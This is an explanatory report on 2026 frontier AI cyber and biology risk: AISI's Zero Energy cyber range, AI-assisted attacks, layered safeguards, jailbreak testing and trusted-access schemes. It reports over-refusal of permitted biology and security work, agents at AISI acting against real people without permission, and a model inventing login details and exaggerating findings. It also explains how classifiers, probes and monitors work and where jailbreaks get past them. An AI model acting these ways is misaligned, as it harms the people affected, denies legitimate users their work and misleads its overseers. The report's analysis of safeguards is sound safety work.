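AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), nobody planted a route into the target, so the models had to find one themselves.

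AISI expected its hardened cyber range to stay difficult for some time, but both Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median cost of a run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and that the newer model was also much faster, with a median time of 15.4 hours against 42.6. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built some of their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

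GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage contrasted that time with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one. AISI has not published how long human attackers take on the same network.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

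- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. It also tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from before its release, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.
- The network had automated protection, but no security team or AI system was watching for attacks and responding. One standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
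- A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold.

The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve on it. The test didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

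AISI concluded that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating, which OpenAI has also given to GPT-6.2 Astra. It pointed especially to the condition about carrying out a novel attack from start to finish. This is the strongest public evidence for the rating so far, and it comes from outside OpenAI.

The configuration error weakens it somewhat, because getting a first foothold is part of a complete attack. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start with an existing foothold.

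The lack of defenders is a bigger problem. Irregular also tested evasion, or avoiding detection, where Astra scored 52% and Sol scored 51%. Although Astra is far better than Sol at breaking in, this evidence suggests it is hardly any better at staying hidden, so a range with an active security team could give quite different results.

### What attackers have done so far

Criminals and states were using AI models in attacks well before Mythos Preview. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, though the model sometimes invented login details or exaggerated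 what it had found.

In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip notes that the International AI Safety Report discussed AI-enabled cyberattacks in largely hypothetical terms in 2025, but its 2026 edition describes real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level actors.

By September 2026 software makers had spent months fixing flaws at a record rate, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). On 3 November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the country could soon face an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Experts had still not seen attackers exploit more flaws in line with the number companies were finding, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

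Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The total number of attacks may not have risen as sharply, since some attackers may be using AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway.

The NCSC attributed the rise largely to freely available attack software designed for red-teaming, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

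These attacks fit the kind of danger that OpenAI's High level covers, which is doing more of what attackers already do. They don't meet the tests for its Critical level, which require a model to discover zero-days or devise a new attack on a hardened network. The NCSC still took AISI's result as a warning about such attacks. Its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), argues that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

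An attacker may not need those abilities, because many real systems are easier to enter than Zero Energy. The models that reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, including Google's, mostly got in by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. In a separate incident at AISI, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. These incidents were accidents during testing rather than attacks by criminals.

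The lack of known Critical-level attacks is only mildly reassuring. When AISI published its result, Astra had been public for about three months and GPT-6.2 Astra for about two weeks. Both public versions had safeguards that AISI had switched off for its test. Investigators could also miss such an attack, since a victim who discovers a zero-day attack may be unable to tell whether a person or a model found the vulnerability.

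## What stops an ordinary user from reaching a withheld capability?

The public versions of the Astra models have the safeguards that AISI switched off for its Zero Energy test, so what an ordinary user can reach depends on how well those safeguards work. Developers use several layers because each one sometimes fails. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers on questions and answers, and keep records to find misuse they missed at the time.

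These layers stop most people who simply ask for something dangerous. They also hinder scientists and security staff whose ordinary work resembles an attacker's, and much of the past year's work on safeguards has gone into reducing this interference.

### One request, layer by layer

Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. A request to Claude Fable 5 for help growing a virus could therefore look identical whether it came from a vaccine maker or from someone planning an attack.

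One safeguard is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. A model that refuses still has the dangerous knowledge, so Anthropic and OpenAI add classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems. These check both the request and the answer, so they may block a dangerous answer even when the question looks innocent.

Anthropic runs this check in two stages for cyber requests to Fable 5.1, the September 2026 version of the model. A simple detector called a probe reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A trained language model then examines only the flagged conversations and uses the probe's result to help decide whether to block them. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI also added classifiers that read internal activity.

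A blocked request to Fable 5 usually goes to a less capable fallback model. At launch in June 2026 this was Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice whenever it took over. By August, flagged biology requests were going to the newer Opus 5. The vaccine scientist would get an answer from Opus 5, or possibly a refusal, because it has its own safeguards.

Falling back to a weaker model makes it easier for a developer to block a whole subject, because a weaker answer annoys users less than no answer. It also limits what an ordinary user can gain from the stronger model. Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently across all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so the model performed almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8. However, the arrangement is only as safe as the weaker model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests of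 Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

With Astra, OpenAI refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, and its monitoring covers more of those users' past activity. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain what makes an account higher-risk, so a legitimate customer would have trouble working out why the model had become less helpful. Another monitor checks for unauthorised actions by Astra itself, and it can pause long tasks that have nothing to do with cybersecurity.

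### The safety margin

In cybersecurity, there is no obvious place for a classifier to draw the line. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. The table gives its policy for Fable 5 as of July, when it restored access to the model.

| Group | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Blocked for general users |
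| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Many allowed, but a large fraction blocked |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing fixes | Allowed, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests from the bottom two groups even though it considers them probably harmless, a practice it calls the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so a harmful one that looks slightly safer than it is should still be blocked. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for this model was much larger than in any earlier launch.

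The margin also makes small failures less serious, because someone who finds a phrasing that gets just past the classifier will most likely reach something Anthropic would have been willing to allow.

Fable 5's broad biology restrictions worked the same way, with an even wider margin. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, including for the many users who never ask about biology. Blocking too much seems a reasonable trade for the public as a whole, but it was a poor one for biologists, who could hardly use the new model for their work.

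### Why most blocked users are harmless

Even a very good classifier will mostly flag innocent people if attackers are rare. Take an imaginary million biology sessions, ten of them by malicious users, and a classifier that catches 95% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones:

- malicious sessions flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- harmless sessions flagged: 999,990 × 0.05 = about 50,000

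Only about one flagged session in 5,000 is malicious. Checking each flagged session for five minutes would take a person more than 4,000 hours. A developer can't sensibly treat a single flag as evidence of bad intent, or ban everyone who is flagged. Sending the request to a weaker model is a much milder response, so it is better suited to a signal that is nearly always wrong.

Looking at several sessions together helps, but only to a degree, because the classifier's mistakes aren't random. If they were, few harmless users would trigger it three times in a row. But a virologist asks about viruses every day and may trigger it every day, while most other users never do.

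Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That average can be misleading because it covers everyone, including people writing code or summarising contracts. For a biologist, most requests in their own field went to Opus 4.8.

### How the blocking narrowed

Complaints began almost at once. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. These tasks are defensive, and Anthropic's published policy classifies incident response as benign. In biology, the classifiers flagged everyday questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork.

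After a jailbreak report led to the temporary suspension of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic trained another cyber classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

For the biology update on 7 August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. An 85% cut in false alarms would leave about 7,500 harmless sessions flagged in the imaginary million, still almost 800 for each malicious one.

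Anthropic didn't publish how many harmful requests the old and new classifiers each caught. It said only that it had verified that the new one would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the classifier became more precise or merely more lenient, though the account of the rewriting suggests it became more precise.

The update mainly helped patients, students and doctors. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company's reason is that harmless and harmful projects can share the same steps. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research in which scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic plans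 to serve professional researchers by giving vetted users fewer restrictions rather than relaxing the public model much further.

Biologists were complaining about other models before Fable 5 existed. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, from LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware on using leading models for bioengineering in May 2026: "my daily experience is one of frustration." LatchBio argues that frequent refusals also reduce scientists' trust in these tools.

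In cybersecurity, the main change came with Fable 5.1 on 1 September, when Anthropic began letting all its users search for flaws in source code, the readable form in which developers write a program. Anthropic still blocks searches of compiled programs, because people without the source code are more often attackers. This is a sensible dividing line because it depends on something a classifier can observe rather than on the user's intentions. It will sometimes block defenders, who also have reasons to examine software whose source code they don't have.

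Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, quotes Anthropic's estimate that users of Anthropic's programming tool would see about 60% fewer interruptions per session than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. The estimate covers all interruptions, so the drop in mistaken ones could be different. Fable 5.1 was still more likely than Opus 5 to block harmless work, because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin for a model with stronger cyber skills.

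The safeguards still lower performance on ordinary programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work done through typed commands, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, TechSpot reported. The two are the same model with different safeguards, so the comparison isolates the safeguards' effect more cleanly than most, though it covers only one benchmark. Citing a footnote by Anthropic, paddo attributes the 5.1-point gap to cyber safeguards firing on tasks with no cyber content.

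According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company kept this arrangement for Fable 5.2, the current public version, which it released on 9 November.

### Stored records and later review

A classifier that checks one conversation at a time will miss an attacker who spreads the work over many. To catch such an attacker, a developer has to store conversations for a while and compare them. This conflicts with the zero-retention agreements that many businesses have, under which the developer doesn't store their data.

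When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days, including those from businesses with such agreements. It already stored consumers' conversations. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored business data by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The company has also promised not to train models on the data.

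Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular, and in a risk report quoted by Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it described a real risk to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it announced that it was testing Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across conversations and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined warning without the text of the conversations. The data stays on the customer's systems, or OpenAI stores it under encryption keys that the customer controls.

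Anthropic then moved in a similar direction, announcing in September a scheme that lets businesses keep the records in their own cloud storage. Automated systems still search the records for signs of serious misuse, but the warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that more than 100 customers helped develop the scheme, including members of a group that represents the largest American banks.

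Sending warnings to the customer should work well against a rogue employee or a thief using stolen login details, because the customer wants to catch both. It would do little about an organisation that is itself planning an attack, which would receive the warnings about its own behaviour. Much therefore depends on which customers Anthropic accepts.

Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 without data retention until the new system was ready. Only weeks earlier, it had called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests. An established bank presumably poses little danger, but Anthropic cites stolen business accounts as a reason for monitoring, and attackers have as much reason to steal a bank's account as any other customer's.

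### What refusal tests can show

Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This cut the failure rate by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI credits new training techniques and presents the figures as a measure of the model's own refusals, which are only one of its layers of protection.

The test is good evidence that Astra's training improved on Sol's. It doesn't measure how likely a determined attacker is to succeed, because attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and repeated failures may draw attention to the account, so the true figure could be higher or lower. An attacker would also have to get past the classifiers.

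OpenAI did not report how often the model refused harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score 100% on this test, so a refusal rate means little without that figure.

In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at SecureBio, measured both for 52 models from ten developers. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote 542 questions, and the researchers put each one to every model ten times. Of these, 398 ask for things that SecureBio thinks an ordinary user shouldn't get. The other 144 are harmless, though some touch on risky subjects.

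The models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the dangerous questions. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, the lowest share of any model, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. Most of the questions these two models wrongly refused were close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous, so the models were misjudging difficult cases rather than rejecting biology in general.

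The researchers first ran the models in the spring, then retested four of them on 2 July:

| Developer and model | Dangerous questions refused, first run | Refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 45% | 73.5% |
| Meta, Llama 3.3 70B | Below 30% | Not retested |

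Three of the four changed by at least 12 points within weeks, with no new model involved. A single test of a hosted model can therefore go out of date quickly.

Google's change is the most informative. It had judged Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below its critical level for biological and similar weapons but added precautionary safeguards anyway. A filter outside the model produced none of the refusals in the first run but almost all of them in July. The model still answered nearly as many harmless questions as before. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* takes this as evidence that a developer can refuse dangerous requests more often without refusing more harmless ones. That is probably right for a developer starting from a low refusal rate, but no model had both Claude's refusal rate and a near-perfect score on harmless questions.

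xAI seems to rely more on the model's own judgement. LatchBio found that the latest version of Grok 4.6 did better than any other model on its own refusal test, mainly because the model recognised the hazards, not because of input classifiers. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) describes this test, which has 107 tasks. According to Marshall and colleagues, 61 of them are routine biology and 46 conceal a hazard, so the model has to notice the danger during the work. Earlier versions of Grok 4.6 had done significantly worse, another sign of how fast these results change.

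Meta's entry is an open-weight model from 2024, so it is weak evidence of the company's current practice. The larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss refused 47.1% of the dangerous questions, the highest rate among the open-weight models.

BioTIER is a limited test because the researchers asked their questions directly, without trying to get around refusals, and counted any substantive answer as a failure, whether or not it was correct or useful. Some low scores also reflect a disagreement about policy. Of the 398 questions, 149 concern research that SecureBio would open to verified scientists but not to the public, and a developer could reasonably choose a different boundary.

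The comparison revealed a shared weakness in one subject, which the researchers left unnamed for safety. That subject accounted for 42–45% of the mistakes by the four strictest models, and most of the 52 models answered every question on it. Developers can see this kind of gap only if someone tests each subject separately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* noted in July 2025 that company frameworks listed general safeguards without specifying which ones suited biology.

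### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak gets past safeguards that would stop a direct request, but jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they unlock. Anthropic calls one minor if it reaches only requests inside the safety margin or just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across a class of dangerous behaviours, which makes it much more useful to an attacker who must complete several different steps.

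Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It aims to make universal jailbreaks so slow and expensive to find that it can detect and fix them before anyone uses them widely. Before Fable 5's launch, outsiders who were offered rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. But AISI made progress towards one during a brief initial test, according to Anthropic. That is a reason not to put too much weight on the outsiders' failure to find one.

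Anthropic reported similar results for Fable 5.1. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on the model and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Four sessions did produce an exploit, but a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Another company, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to request 200 pieces of harmful or dual-use information and got useful answers to two requests, both for dual-use information.

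Developers have lacked an agreed way to decide which jailbreaks matter most. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It combines scores for four things:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
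- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak rates 0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak exposes a critical flaw in widely used software, or if there is no quick fix. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

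Capability gain measures the risk a jailbreak adds beyond what existing tools already allow, so the same jailbreak's rating can fall over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model finding a notorious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could have found the flaw then, the jailbreak would have rated as severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output would rate 0.

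Putting capability gain first on the scale is sensible, but it also supported Anthropic's argument in the summer that the jailbreak behind Fable 5's suspension was minor because weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. American government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that the safeguards were very strong, though this too comes from Anthropic's account.

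The discoverability scores are probably the least stable. A jailbreak that one trusted researcher has kept secret scores zero on this point, but would score the maximum as soon as somebody posted it online. The scale also covers only cybersecurity, and a biological version would be harder to write because the results of a jailbreak are much harder to test in biology.

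## Who gets the less restricted version, and on what terms?

Safeguards strict enough for the public also hinder security testers and virologists. Developers therefore offer trusted access, in which they check who a user is and what the work involves, then provide a version of the model with fewer safeguards. In cybersecurity, thousands of flaws have been found this way, though maintainers have fixed only a small share of those in open-source software. In biology, most scientists are still waiting for access to the strongest models.

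### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders through a scheme called Project Glasswing, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. The launch partners were the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, and ten large American companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to groups that help secure open-source projects.

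The purpose was to give defenders a head start. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models before long, perhaps without safeguards, and wanted flaws in widely used software fixed by then. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, estimated that this would happen in 6 to 12 months. Anthropic also added about 150 organisations to the project, from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

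Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that it did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public, relying on classifiers that also blocked a lot of legitimate security work.

In August, Anthropic began giving business customers Mythos 5's results without direct access to the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code through a product called Claude Security. They get a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they can't instruct Mythos 5 to write an exploit. A person has to approve every fix. This reaches many more companies than Glasswing did and gives them much less to misuse.

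### Three tiers of access

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had been giving vetted security teams looser safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The merged programme covers Mythos models as well. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms:

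| Tier | Who qualifies | What it unblocks | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security staff, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and independent researchers | Incident response, analysis of malicious software, checking whether a flaw is real | Identity check, multi-factor login, access keys replaced at least weekly |
| Red Team Access | Organisations whose staff attack systems with the owner's permission | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Evidence of professional testing work, background checks, company-controlled devices, at most 75 users |
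| Specialized Access | A few organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Break-in tests of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | In-depth review with the US government, further device security, at most 25 users |

Members of every tier must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. An organisation that already has an exemption from this requirement for Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work. Approval normally covers only the member's own systems, and a security firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data remain prohibited in every tier, and the biology safeguards stay on.

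The first two tiers differ greatly. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on 50 cyber tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for Defense Access and none for Red Team Access, where the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. Anthropic said such results gave it confidence that it could widen access safely. That is fair for Defense Access, but for Red Team Access the result shows only that the safeguards don't obstruct the work, so safety depends on approving the right people and noticing any misuse.

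Existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access, the least restricted tier. New applicants must show what they can't do with Red Team Access, and Anthropic tells most infrastructure operators that they don't need Specialized Access. The existing members had already met security requirements of their own, but they seem to have kept access that a similar organisation would now struggle to get.

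### OpenAI's schemes and the biology programmes

OpenAI runs a comparable scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Approved defenders get looser safeguards on its general models, and some also get the Cyber variants. OpenAI gives unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos, then restricted its own cyber model, according to a TechCrunch headline quoted in the newsletter AppSec Santa.

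OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind, its main offering for biologists, to vetted organisations. Its *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of GPT-Rosalind for defensive work such as modelling epidemics, watching for outbreaks and developing medical countermeasures. OpenAI argues in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that frontier AI should "meaningfully advantage" the people who prevent and respond to biological threats.

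OpenAI has a separate scheme that gives selected institutions a less restricted version of its ordinary services. They must already have a service agreement with OpenAI, which also reviews their biosafety and security controls. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI concedes that the standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some beneficial research.

Anthropic has moved more slowly in biology. It announced plans for an access programme in June, as The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported. By September it had enrolled the first participants in a Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. They can use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards adapted to professional research, and the model's other safeguards stay in place.

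### Flaws found, verified and fixed

Reports about Glasswing often mix counts of found, verified and fixed flaws, although the number found is far larger than the number fixed. A *found* flaw is one the model has reported, a *verified* flaw is one someone has confirmed is real, and a *fixed* flaw is one the maintainer has removed from the software.

Anthropic's biggest total is for verified flaws. Its October announcement reported at least 129,000 from Glasswing partners between April and July, and another 5,500 from its own scanning of open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Only some partners answered the survey behind their total, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The total is probably an undercount, but the multiplier is hard to rely on because the partners with the most to report may have been the most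 likely to answer.

Mozilla, one of the partners, found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Another partner, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla's figure is more useful because it includes the fixes. The increase between versions may be partly because Mozilla searched harder the second time.

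Open-source software has done much worse. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it reports to open-source projects. By early November its totals showed 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed, according to the security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes had been added since September. Another 1,654 findings were duplicates.

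Maintainers have fixed 0.6% of all findings. That understates their progress because only 7,349 findings had been made public, but the fixes still amount to only 3% of those.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later count of 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, with 629 (12%) confirmed as patched. A rise from 217 fixes to 629 within a month would be far faster than the earlier pace of 15 in two months, so the two tallies probably count different things. On either count, the great majority of the flaws still had no confirmed fix.

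VulnCheck's figures are a poor guide to Glasswing as a whole, though. Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that outsiders can measure only the open-source part. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly fixes it, the flaw doesn't appear in the ledger.

VulnCheck also traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. This could be because most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or because defenders reached them first.

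### Why fixing is slower than finding

A model can scan a thousand projects at once, but a person then has to confirm each flaw, write a fix that doesn't break anything else and release it, and users have to install it. By May, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of whose maintainers are volunteers. Independent security firms had checked 1,752 of the flaws.

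Organisations with paid staff can move faster, even with a weaker model. Anthropic said in May, according to CyberScoop, that customers had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Security, which then ran on the public Opus 4.7. Lack of access to the strongest model evidently did not hold most defenders back.

Sending maintainers more reports can add to the problem. Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends reports that no human has reviewed, but only to projects that opt in, according to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026). VulnCheck found that curl's maintainers had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Somebody had to read all of them, though some of the 19 may still have been ordinary bugs worth fixing, and curl is only one project.

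Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software, partly so they can automate fixes. But AI-written fixes can introduce new flaws, so they also need human review.

From January 2027, Anthropic will also cut the time maintainers have before it discloses a flaw from 90 days to 30 for high- or critical-severity flaws and 45 for all others (Anthropic, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). It is doing so because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw (Zorz, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, 2026). If an attacker finds the flaw early in the 90 days, keeping it secret for the rest of that time doesn't protect users.

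But a deadline doesn't give volunteer maintainers more time to fix flaws. If maintainers can't keep up, Anthropic will end up publishing more flaws that have no fix. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, Anthropic will negotiate longer timetables for some flaws, such as those in critical infrastructure.

Trusted access in cybersecurity is meant to give defenders a head start. This helps only to the extent that they fix flaws before attackers catch up, because a flaw that someone has found but not fixed is still open to attack.

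### Who comes first, and who decides?

Glasswing's launch partners were all American and nearly all very large. The European Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received formal invitations only around the June expansion, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Invites EU and Expands Controlled Access to Its Mythos Cyber AI*. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of American organisations could use it, though Anthropic said it was working with the US government to add partners in the US and abroad.

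The argument for starting with the makers of the most widely used software is that it protects the most people per partner, because a fix in a popular browser or operating system protects everyone who installs it, wherever they live. This is convincing for shared software, but such fixes do little for a small water company whose weak point is its own configuration or custom software. Such organisations need to use the model themselves. Defense Access now helps, since even an individual on a paid plan can apply and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

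Critics also object that a private company decides who counts as a legitimate defender. Anthropic can withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the published terms mention no appeal to anyone outside the company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the launch partners, also sell access to Claude through their cloud services, so Anthropic was partly choosing among its own business partners.

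Published criteria make the choice less arbitrary. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or public credit for discovering a flaw, both of which outsiders can check. The US government helps review Specialized Access, so Anthropic doesn't decide alone there, although this may not reassure foreign applicants. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects of this kind. That would probably be an improvement, but the October programme still leaves admission to the company.

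### Stolen and misused accounts

Vetting also makes some accounts especially worth stealing. An attacker who takes over a Red Team account gets a model that, on Anthropic's own test, performs as though it had no safeguards. The programme's login rules, short-lived keys and limits on user numbers make theft harder. From 15 December, even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant logins and ban long-lived keys. However, applicants mostly vouch for these controls themselves.

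An approved user may also turn out to be dishonest. AppSec Santa describes a case under the earlier version of the programme in which Claude blocked some research in the morning and Anthropic approved the application that afternoon. Honest researchers need fast approval, but a check that takes a few hours can establish someone's identity much more easily than their intentions.

Retained data helps reviewers investigate misuse afterwards, and people who have given their real names have more to lose if they are caught. But authorised break-in tests look just like attacks. A reviewer would need to know whether the target's owner had agreed, and the conversation may not show that. Anthropic therefore asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

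### Why biologists are harder to vet

Academic biologists have more reason to complain than most security staff. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers discounted plans to academic laboratories but still limits biology and chemistry researchers to Opus models.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* shows some of what those without access are missing. Mythos 5.1 used open-source tools to design proteins that bind to particular targets, a common first step in making a drug, and two outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory. Nearly half of the designs worked across 12 targets, compared with a typical 10–15%. Few academic laboratories could repeat the project with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the model's successor is also available only to vetted organisations.

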